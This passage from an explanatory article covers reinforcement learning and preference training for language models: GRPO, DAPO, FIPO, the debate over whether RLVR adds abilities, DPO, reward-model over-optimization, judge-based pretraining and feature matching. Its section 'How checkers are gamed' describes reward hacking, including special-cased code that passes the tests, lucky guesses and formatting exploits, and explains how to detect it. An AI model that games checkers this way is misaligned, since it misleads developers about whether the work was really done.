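where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 2 of 8 responses pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$. Each passing response has an advantage of $0.75/0.433=1.73$, and each failing one $-0.25/0.433=-0.58$. For the choice of `set`, the eight contributions average 0.433. A step of half that size raises its probability from 0.25 to about 0.29.

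Rare outcomes get the largest advantages:

| Passing responses out of 8 | Advantage if passing | Advantage if failing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight responses pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is common on hard problems. When each response has a 1 percent chance of passing, all eight fail 92 percent of the time. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, drops such groups and samples others until it has enough groups that contain both passes and failures.

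Generating responses is slow, so developers use each batch for several updates. After the first update, the model differs from the one that generated the responses. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. It clips this ratio to stop any one batch from changing the model too much. With a limit of 1.2, this batch stops pushing up the probability of `set` once it has risen from 0.25 to above 0.30.

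GRPO also subtracts a KL penalty, which measures how far the model has moved from a frozen reference copy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. At each position the penalty is a small coefficient times

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\sum_v p_\theta(v)\log\frac{p_\theta(v)}{p_{\text{ref}}(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Moving `set` from 0.25 to 0.29 gives a divergence of 0.004, while moving it to 0.90 gives 0.95. Clipping limits the change from one batch, and the KL penalty limits the total change over a whole run. It guards skills the checker doesn't test, such as fluent writing, and makes it harder for the model to settle on strange text that happens to pass. With a reliable checker there is less to guard against, and DAPO leaves the penalty out.

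### One score for thousands of tokens

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a proof goes wrong in its last line, the update discourages the correct steps before it just as much. This partly evens out over many samples, since harmless tokens appear in both passing and failing responses, but the model has to generate a lot of text. Ma and colleagues trained on batches of 8,192 responses. At 10,000 tokens each, a batch contains about 82 million generated tokens and 8,192 pass/fail results. Earlier work by the same team found that reinforcement learning left the model's predictions unchanged at more than 98 percent of positions, so most of those tokens didn't need an update.

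An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the advantage at each token. FIPO tries to get token-level advantages without that network. It looks at how the current round of updates has changed the probabilities of the tokens that follow:

$$F_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\log\frac{p_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{p_{\text{old}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})},\qquad \tilde A_t=A\cdot\operatorname{clip}\left(e^{F_t},\,1,\,1.2\right)$$

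Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the response, and $\gamma$ halves a token's weight for every 32 positions it lies after the current one. Suppose the log-probabilities of a token and the two after it change by 0.05, 0.10 and −0.02, and no later ones change. Then $F_t$ is about 0.13, the multiplier is 1.14, and an advantage of 1.73 becomes 1.97. In a failing response, the same multiplier makes the penalty larger. FIPO leaves out tokens whose probability has grown extremely fast, because one run without this safeguard collapsed after about 70 steps.

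This only loosely measures a token's effect on what follows. FIPO checks whether training has already made the text after the token more likely, with about nine tenths of the weight on the first 100 tokens of that text. It doesn't test what would have happened after a different token. On the first update after sampling, the old and new models are the same, so every multiplier is 1.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with no earlier training on long reasoning, and compared FIPO with DAPO on a mathematics competition, the AIME. Scores are in percent:

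| Test | Method | Average accuracy | Majority vote of 32 | At least one of 32 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| AIME 2024 | FIPO | 56 | 73 | 83 |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | 38 | 47 | 63 |
| AIME 2025 | FIPO | 43 | 50 | 67 |

FIPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at 58 percent. Each year's test has 30 problems, so the differences in the last column amount to one problem each. The average response also grew from about 4,000 tokens to more than 10,000 as the model began to recheck its work, so the comparison can't show whether FIPO assigns credit better or mainly encourages longer reasoning. Accuracy and length often rise together without FIPO. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 climbed from 68 to 80 percent during reinforcement learning, with responses averaging over 20,000 tokens.

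The FIPO experiments cover only mathematics, one training dataset, and base models not trained on long-reasoning data. Ma and colleagues don't expect the gains to carry over to code, and they say learning from a larger model's written reasoning still works better for smaller models.

### What rewards add to prediction

Tsilivis and colleagues studied a task that a model learns through prediction followed by rewards, but not through prediction alone. The model reads a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and must give their product. Most training examples contain only the answer after the list. The rest include the running products. For the list 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, the running products are 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, and the last one is the answer. Each running product is easy to learn to compute from the one before it, while finding the product of 50 numbers in a single step is extremely hard.

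When a quarter of the examples were long, a small Transformer trained on more than 10 million examples still did no better than guessing under greedy decoding. It had learned the long method and used it in about a quarter of its samples. Greedy decoding never chose it, though. The first token of a long answer is the first number in the list, and a short guess begins with that number half the time. If $q$ is the share of long examples, the chance that an answer starting this way continues is

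$$\frac{q}{q+\frac{1-q}{2}}=\frac{2q}{1+q}$$

For $q=0.25$ this is 0.40, so the most likely next token ends the answer. The value exceeds one half only when $q$ is greater than one third, the threshold Tsilivis and colleagues found in their experiments.

Rewards increase the share of long answers in the mixture, because long answers are always right and short ones are right half the time. Keeping only correct answers doubles the odds of a long one, so the share of long answers rises from 25 to 40 percent after one round and to 57 percent after two. Even if only 1 percent of examples were long, the share would pass one third after six rounds. In the experiments, accuracy rose to 100 percent almost immediately, and answers became longer. Tsilivis and colleagues prove the result for a simpler linear model, provided that the share of long examples doesn't shrink exponentially as the list gets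 longer.

The same pattern appeared when small models multiplied five-digit numbers. Greedy accuracy stayed near zero during prediction training and rose rapidly with rewards. On seven-digit numbers, when 10 percent of the examples were long, the model never learned the long method, and rewards couldn't help. A pretrained Llama model was also fine-tuned on school mathematics examples, only 5 percent of which included reasoning. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned on reasoning in every example, and then higher. Its later responses no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples, so it was probably drawing on its original pretraining.

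### Whether the training adds abilities

In the product task, the model could already solve the problem before reinforcement learning, but did so unreliably. Whether RLVR ever does more than this is the main dispute about it. Researchers usually test it with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance is $1-(1-p)^k$. An example with two made-up problems shows how one attempt and many can give opposite verdicts:

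| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 10% | 90% |
| Success rate on problem B | 2% | 0% |
| pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with RLVR solved more mathematics, code and visual reasoning problems than their base models with one attempt per problem, but fewer with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RLVR-trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Adding a KL penalty barely changed pass@1 but greatly lowered pass@128, so it did not preserve the variety of solutions. Next-token training on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve.

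Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit on what RLVR can achieve. Part of their evidence is that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, though they checked this on only two problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly argues that ordinary RLVR mostly reweights answers the model already samples.

One reply is that these runs were too short or explored too little. NVIDIA's ProRL trained for thousands of steps before its gains levelled off. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training that model with 512 responses per problem instead of 16, and its mathematics results improved again. A method that the model uses 1 percent of the time is missing from 85 percent of groups of 16 responses, but from fewer than 1 percent of groups of 512. However, the test used a single 1.5-billion-parameter model, and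 higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the original model couldn't have produced the new solutions.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language for puzzles and chose a family of 100 test problems on which a 4-billion-parameter model failed all 128 attempts at each. Training with plain GRPO didn't help, because every response failed. They then rewarded the share of test cases passed, and the model improved enough for a few programs to pass completely. After they switched back to pass/fail rewards, the success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100 percent. The original model had no success in 12,800 attempts, so its success rate was almost certainly below 0.03 percent, and it is a stretch to call the improvement greater reliability. The trained models also handled harder and recombined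 versions of related tasks, but generally not ones that needed a new kind of solution.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, explain why both sides can be right. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on synthetic problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 on longer problems too. Using much harder problems did not produce the same gains. The model also needed basic skills from pretraining. Reinforcement learning extended its reasoning to a new type of story when such stories made up 1 percent of the pretraining data, but not when they made up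 0.1 percent. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) similarly reports that reinforcement learning combines skills only after the model has learned each one.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions. In their 7-billion-parameter model, increasing training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3 to 37.7 percent and lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

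Training only on problems with eight failures raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is possible because Chen and colleagues gave every failure a reward of −1 instead of comparing it with its group, so the model still learned to avoid those answers. They then built a method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes:

| | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
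|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| Weighted by problem | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

On two other benchmarks, the weighted method's pass@256 was within 0.2 points of the base model's. The method mostly prevents losses, and its one large gain amounts to three AIME problems. Still, these results show that training on rewards doesn't have to cause the drop Yue and colleagues found.

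Reinforcement learning may be more likely to add new abilities when models use tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model to search for information. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the first, the trained model solved five that the original had failed in 64 attempts, and failed one that the original had solved. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 22 percent of the time. Zhai and colleagues consider the gain specific to such chained searches, but the counts were the same for questions with two independent searches. Their comparison with fine-tuning on demonstrations provides stronger evidence. On the chained questions, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine that the fine-tuned model couldn't, and failed one that the fine-tuned model solved.

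Some recent results don't show whether training adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of linked problems and raised its accuracy on chains of three from 46 to 74 percent, but either explanation could account for a rise in average accuracy. Bangera and Gupta (2026) argue in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* that training improves only reliability. However, their 1-billion-parameter model's pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent, which fits a small gain in ability at least as well.

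On familiar mathematics and code, standard RLVR mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, and long runs can reduce coverage. It can also add abilities when the model has the component skills and training gives it some way to reach a first success. None of these experiments used a model larger than 32 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the largest current models follow the same pattern. Greater reliability helps someone who needs one good answer, but someone who can check hundreds of attempts may do better with an earlier checkpoint.

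### How checkers are gamed

RLVR reinforces any answer that passes, even for the wrong reason. The line `return 2 if 3 in xs else 4` passes both tests for the second-largest-number problem, `[3, 1, 2]` and `[5, 5, 4]`, but is useless on other lists. If the model writes special cases like this 5 percent of the time and correct programs 1 percent of the time, five sixths of the rewarded responses are special cases, and training makes them more common.

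Guessing is a milder form of the problem. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to AIME problems that their models rarely solved. The base model produced at least one correct line of reasoning for five of six problems, and the trained model did so for four of six. The correct answers without sound reasoning were apparently lucky guesses. Scoring the steps as well as the answer reduces the reward for such guesses, and Zhang and colleagues found that it also reduced reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing what the reward is meant to measure.

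Checkers also reward correct formatting. Many accept an answer only if it is in a marked box, so a model can raise its score by learning where to put the answer. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. They suggest that part of the early gain from RLVR comes from better formatting, which may help explain why even very small or faulty reward signals sometimes seem to work.

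Partial credit can also let a model earn reward without solving the task. When Sun and colleagues rewarded only the share of test cases passed, the reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, while fewer than 0.01 percent of programs passed every test. Penalties can also make reward a misleading measure of accuracy. Because the reward included a penalty for very long responses, DAPO earned a higher average training reward than FIPO despite its lower accuracy on the AIME.

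For code, the best way to expose gaming is to run the programs on inputs not used in training and compare the results with those of a correct program that is simple but slow. For mathematics, rescoring the base and trained models with a more lenient format rule shows how much of a gain comes from formatting. A training score that rises while the score on new problems stays flat is a warning, but it doesn't prove gaming. Chen and colleagues saw training success climb from 69 to 77 percent while accuracy on new problems stayed near 72 percent, which they attributed to overtraining on problems the model could already solve.

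Someone still needs to read a sample of passing responses, preferably starting with the hardest problems, where lucky passes make up a larger share of the responses that the update reinforces. If 1 percent of responses pass by luck, they make up about 2 percent of the reinforced responses on a problem that the model solves properly half the time, but half of them on a problem that it solves properly 1 percent of the time.

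## Scoring whole responses when no checker exists

An automatic checker can't decide whether a summary is clear or advice is sensible. For such tasks, a score can come from people's choices between responses, from a strong language model's judgment, or from how closely a response resembles real text. Training then uses the score much as it would use a checker's. But these scores are less reliable, and a model trained against one for long enough learns to exploit its errors.

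### Turning comparisons into scores

Developers usually show people two responses and ask which is better, instead of asking for a mark. To turn these choices into scores, they use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the chance that a person prefers $y_a$ to $y_b$ is

$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_a)-r(x,y_b))}}$$

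Equal scores give a 50 percent chance. A gap of 1 gives 73 percent, a gap of 2 gives 88 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. The chance depends only on the gap, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it, and a score of 2 has no meaning by itself.

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that produces this score. Its training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the person's choice. If it scores the preferred response 1 point below the other, that probability is 27 percent and the loss is 1.31, whereas scoring it 1 point above gives a loss of 0.31. Once trained, the reward model can score new responses without further human work.

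### Training on preferences directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model because a reliable one is hard to train and a poor one can greatly affect the result, according to the 2025 textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*.

The method starts from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference copy, the model with the best balance of reward and penalty is

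$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose two responses are equally likely at first and have scores of 1 and 0. With $\beta=1$, the best model writes the first one 73 percent of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it does so more than 99.99 percent of the time.

As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows, one can rearrange this formula to recover the reward from the model:

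$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels out of the gap. Putting the gap into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that needs only the model, the reference copy, and pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

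Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. With $\beta=0.1$, a score gap of 1 requires the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one to grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the rejected response keeps its probability and the preferred one has 200 tokens, each of those tokens has to become only about 5 percent more likely. Because the loss depends only on the gap, training can also lower both probabilities, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor.

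*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method and reports that it matched or outperformed existing methods of reinforcement learning from human feedback, with almost no tuning. In its basic form, the method learns from a fixed set of pairs of responses, whereas a reward model can also score new responses that the language model writes later in training.

### Over-optimization

Selecting high-scoring responses also selects for errors that make scores too high. Past a certain point, further selection raises the learned score but lowers true quality, which researchers call over-optimization.

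Measuring this with people would take a huge number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of responses and treated its score as the true quality of a response. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs. Finally, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each smaller reward model, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned score.

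With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as the learned score went on climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the measurements well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, the gold score would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 samples and fall to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

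Random noise in the learned score can't explain the fall in quality. If the noise is normally distributed and varies as much as true quality does, half of any gain in the learned score is real, so further optimization is inefficient but doesn't lower quality. For quality to drop, the reward model's errors must grow as responses become less like the ones it trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may continue to reward length after extra words stop helping. Gao and colleagues had seen trained models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

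DPO can also over-optimize, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Direct Preference Optimization* reported a slight drop in performance during training and left open whether over-optimization was the cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality and found that win rates follow the same curve as in reinforcement learning. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting the objective for length did not stop over-optimization and may have made it worse, so reliance on length is probably only one of the errors involved.

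### What limits over-optimization

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, $b$ fell steadily as reward models grew, so the gold score declined more slowly. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. The size of the model being trained mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

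Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a given number of comparisons can take a model. Their theory treats the scores of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_r$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true score can't exceed

$$\sigma_r\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

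where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit has a simple reason. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so the data can at best identify the best of those that are relevant, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The formula also suggests how to set the KL budget. Ten times as many comparisons support an increase of only $\log 10$, or 2.3.

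Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gold score, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1 percent. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the evidence for strongly diminishing returns is better than the evidence for this exact formula. The theory also leaves out anything a reward model learns about responses that nobody compared, whereas the experiments tested the reward models on new prompts. The experiments covered best-of-$n$ and an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing samples, but they did not train a language model or involve people.

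Developers have several other remedies:

- **Stopping early.** An independent score can show when to stop. A KL penalty is a common alternative, but Gao and colleagues found that it acted much like stopping early and gave no better gold score at the same KL divergence. They caution that this may depend on their settings.
- **Collecting fresh comparisons.** People compare the current model's responses, and the developer trains a new reward model on them before continuing. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a run into $k$ such rounds adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round, and it must fail when rounds become very short.
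- **Scoring cautiously.** A developer can train several reward models and use a low estimate when they disagree. Aouad and colleagues note that such methods reduce over-optimization, though one study they cite found that they don't eliminate it. Reward models that share an error won't disagree about it.

### A strong model as judge during pretraining

Human comparisons come late in training because they are expensive. Self-Improving Pretraining, a method from Meta, uses an existing chatbot-style model as the judge and starts during pretraining. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, cut each training document into pieces of 128 tokens. The model reads everything up to some point, called the prefix, and has to write the next piece, called the suffix. Imagine a forum thread that has turned abusive. Training can then choose among three kinds of continuation:

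- the original suffix, in which the abuse continues
- a rewritten suffix, in which a strong model steers the thread back to civil discussion
- one or more rollouts, written by the model in training

The prefix stays abusive, so the model is exposed to bad text and learns how to respond to it. A judge scores the candidates, and DPO then trains the model with the highest-scoring candidate as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. A simpler variant trains the model only on the best candidate, using the next-token loss.

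Early in training, the model's rollouts are poor, so the judge mostly picks the original or rewritten suffix. As the rollouts improve, the judge picks them more often, and the model learns more from its own writing. This happened both in models trained from scratch and in one that had already been pretrained.

The main experiments continued the pretraining of a Llama model with 1.4 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues trained it separately for quality, factuality and safety, with 16 rollouts per prefix:

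| Measure | Original model | More next-token training | Self-Improving Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality: win rate over the original model | 50.0 | 49.0 | 86.3 |
| Factuality score | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |
| Safety score | 76.9 | 75.5 | 91.1 |

Tan and colleagues report relative gains of 36.2 percent in factuality and 18.5 percent in safety over the original model. The gains are 30.9 and 20.7 percent over the model with more next-token training on the same dataset. Neither comparison accounts for the computation spent on rollouts and judging. With 16 rollouts, comparing every pair takes 120 verdicts per prefix. A shortcut that compared every candidate with a single one reduced the quality win rate in the safety run from 73.6 to 59.6 percent.

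The runs behind these headline results did not use rewrites. The quality and factuality runs used only rollouts, while the safety run used rollouts and the original suffix. Adding rewrites to the safety run lowered its safety score from 91.1 to 88.9. Rewrites helped more in training from scratch, where next-token training on rewritten suffixes raised the safety score from 85.2 to 96.7 without a judge. Adding a judge and rollouts raised it only to 97.5, but increased the win rate against the already pretrained Llama from 1.6 to 32.4 percent.

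### How much of the gain comes from the judge

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the judge in the quality and factuality runs. It also evaluated the results, using the same quality instructions as in training. The win rate of 86.3 percent therefore shows that the model learned to write what this judge prefers, and people might rate its responses lower. When Tan and colleagues trained with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama judge instead, using 8 rollouts, the win rate was 72.1 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. The difference may come partly from GPT-OSS-120B being a better judge and partly from using the same judge for training and testing.

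The safety run is more convincing because the Llama model judged responses during training and GPT-OSS-120B judged them only in evaluation. But a safety score can still mislead. In one variant, the model trained on its own single rollouts with no judge and collapsed into meaningless strings of words and symbols. It scored 99.5 on safety but won 2 percent of quality comparisons.

Results on multiple-choice tests, which need no judge, also improved, though by less. The quality run raised the average of eight standard benchmarks from 47.6 to 50.8, and the factuality run raised one TruthfulQA score from 22.4 to 27.7. The model therefore gained more than a style that the judge scores highly.

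Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a stronger one. Tan and colleagues argue that it doesn't explain their results, because their 1.4-billion-parameter model beat an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model, the same size as their fine-tuned judge, in safety and quality. This comparison is weak evidence, since the larger model had not been trained to follow instructions, while the judges had. In the main runs, every candidate came from the model itself or the original document, so the model didn't copy text from the judge. The method therefore distils the judge's preferences, which came from its own post-training, more than its wording.

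A direct test would train a second copy of the model on continuations written by GPT-OSS-120B, using the same amount of computation. None of the reported variants does this. The closest, next-token training on rewrites, scored 52.7 percent on quality and 86.5 percent on safety, both below the full method. But the rewriter had learned to copy safe text unchanged, so training on its rewrites could do little to improve quality.

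In the factuality run, the judge treated the original suffix as accurate, though it could also use its own knowledge. A rollout that corrects an error in the original may therefore lose points.

### Matching the features of real text

Energy-based fine-tuning needs neither comparisons nor a judge. It uses example responses, as supervised fine-tuning does, but it compares them with the model's own rollouts. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, pass both kinds of text through a frozen copy of the starting model and record its internal activations at three depths. These activations form a feature vector $\phi$. Training brings the average features of the rollouts closer to those of real text:

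$$L_{\text{FM}}=\mathbb{E}_{c}\left\lVert \mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p_\theta}[\phi(c,\hat y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \text{data}}[\phi(c,y)]\right\rVert^2$$

where $c$ is the text so far, $\hat y$ is a rollout and $y$ is a real continuation. Since the rollouts are samples, training needs a policy gradient, and the loss leads to this reward for rollout $j$ out of $n$:

$$r_j=\underbrace{2\,\phi(c,\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(c,y)}_{\text{alignment}}-\underbrace{\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\phi(c,\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(c,\hat y_k)}_{\text{diversity}}$$

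The alignment term is large when a rollout resembles the real continuation. The diversity term lowers the reward for rollouts that resemble the model's other rollouts.

Take the text "These berries are", and suppose that real texts continue with "edible" 60 percent of the time and "toxic" 40 percent. Let their feature vectors be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If the model writes "edible" 90 percent of the time, the average rewards are:

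| Rollout | Alignment | Diversity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| edible | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | −0.6 |
| toxic | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.6 |

The update makes "toxic" more likely. At 60 percent "edible", both rewards are zero and the model stops changing. With the alignment term alone, "edible" would always get the higher reward, and the model would end up writing only that.

With these two vectors, the method has the same target as next-token training. It differs when features capture meaning or cover several tokens. "Poisonous" would probably have features close to those of "toxic", so the two words would get almost the same reward.

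Jelassi and colleagues first whiten the features, rescaling them so that a few strongly correlated directions don't dominate. They can also add the next-token loss with a small weight. To get many rollouts from one document, they start a group of four 8-token rollouts every 8 tokens, so a 1,024-token document provides 127 starting points.

### Results for feature matching

The main comparison fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on programming questions with reference solutions. Checker training used unit tests, and "warm start" means that the model had supervised fine-tuning first. The accuracies are shares of problems solved, averaged over three code benchmarks, and the last column is the next-token loss on held-out text from the training dataset:

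| Training | Greedy | pass@1 | pass@16 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.484 | 0.424 | 0.715 | 0.338 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.483 | 0.455 | 0.728 | 0.289 |
| Checker rewards | 0.535 | 0.510 | 0.752 | 0.774 |
| Checker rewards, warm start | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.749 | 0.389 |
| Feature matching | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.771 | 0.207 |
| Feature matching, warm start | 0.534 | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.190 |

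Feature matching clearly beat supervised fine-tuning and roughly equalled checker rewards, without running any tests. One example task was to count overlapping occurrences of a string. The solutions from the supervised and checker-trained models missed the overlaps because they skipped ahead by the full length of each match, while the feature-trained model's solution moved ahead one character at a time.

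Surprisingly, feature matching also achieved a lower cross-entropy than supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes that loss directly. The next-token term explains only part of this, because cross-entropy was still about 0.25 without it. Jelassi and colleagues suggest that, with whitening, feature matching approximates a cross-entropy over whole sequences once the model is close to the data. The advantage disappeared on raw Python code without questions or tests, where cross-entropy was 0.499 for feature matching and 0.501 for supervised fine-tuning. Feature matching still had higher greedy accuracy on that data, at 0.548 compared with 0.504.

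With checker rewards, the reference solutions became less likely under the model, and their cross-entropy rose to 0.774. This can happen when a model settles on a different but correct style, so it doesn't mean that the model writes worse programs. A KL penalty, which this run lacked, would probably have limited the rise, and a warm start alone cut the figure in half.

For translation, the reward came from BLEU, a measure of word overlap, instead of a checker. With a warm start, the model trained by feature matching scored 0.734 on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, and the model trained on BLEU rewards scored 0.724. The BLEU-trained model scored higher on BLEU itself, at 0.195 compared with 0.185 for feature matching.

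An 8-token rollout is too short to contain most functions, let alone a long argument. The features of longer outputs also improved, but the experiments didn't cover tasks that need long reasoning. Jelassi and colleagues also trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which raised greedy accuracy on the HumanEval benchmark from 0.37 to 0.60 for the 3-billion model and from 0.55 to 0.69 for the 7-billion model. They compared these two only with the same models before this training, so they established an advantage over other methods only for models smaller than these.

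The comparison somewhat favours feature matching because Jelassi and colleagues tuned it more. They tried nine combinations of its two main settings, four configurations of supervised fine-tuning and two batch sizes for checker rewards, and the table shows the best results for each method. Supervised fine-tuning was much faster than the other two methods, taking half an hour on a single GPU for one pass through the coding data. Checker rewards took about 28 hours on two GPUs, and feature matching took about 36 hours with code that the researchers had not yet optimized.

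It is also unclear how much the gain depends on the features capturing meaning. A feature network with random weights did only modestly worse than the pretrained one, and a 7-billion-parameter network did no better than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Some of the gain may therefore come simply from training on rollouts and comparing them with real text.

### Choosing a source for the score

Feature matching suits tasks with good example responses but no way to check new ones, such as translation or code without tests. Its target is the example text, including any errors, so it isn't a way to make a model more truthful or helpful than its examples. Supervised fine-tuning is much faster, so it should come first, with feature matching added if rollouts remain poor.

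Human comparisons are more useful than human-written examples when people can recognize a good response more easily than they can write one. For a fixed set of comparisons, direct preference optimization (DPO) is simpler than training a separate reward model. A reward model is worth training when a developer plans to score many new responses or collect fresh comparisons as the language model changes.

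A model judge makes sense when there is too much text for people to score, as in pretraining, and when someone has already shown that the judge is reliable on that kind of text. The judge must be better than the model being trained, so the method is more useful for building small models than for improving the strongest one available. Quality, factuality and safety need separate scores, because Tan and colleagues found that training for either safety or factuality did not improve the other.

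### Auditing a judge

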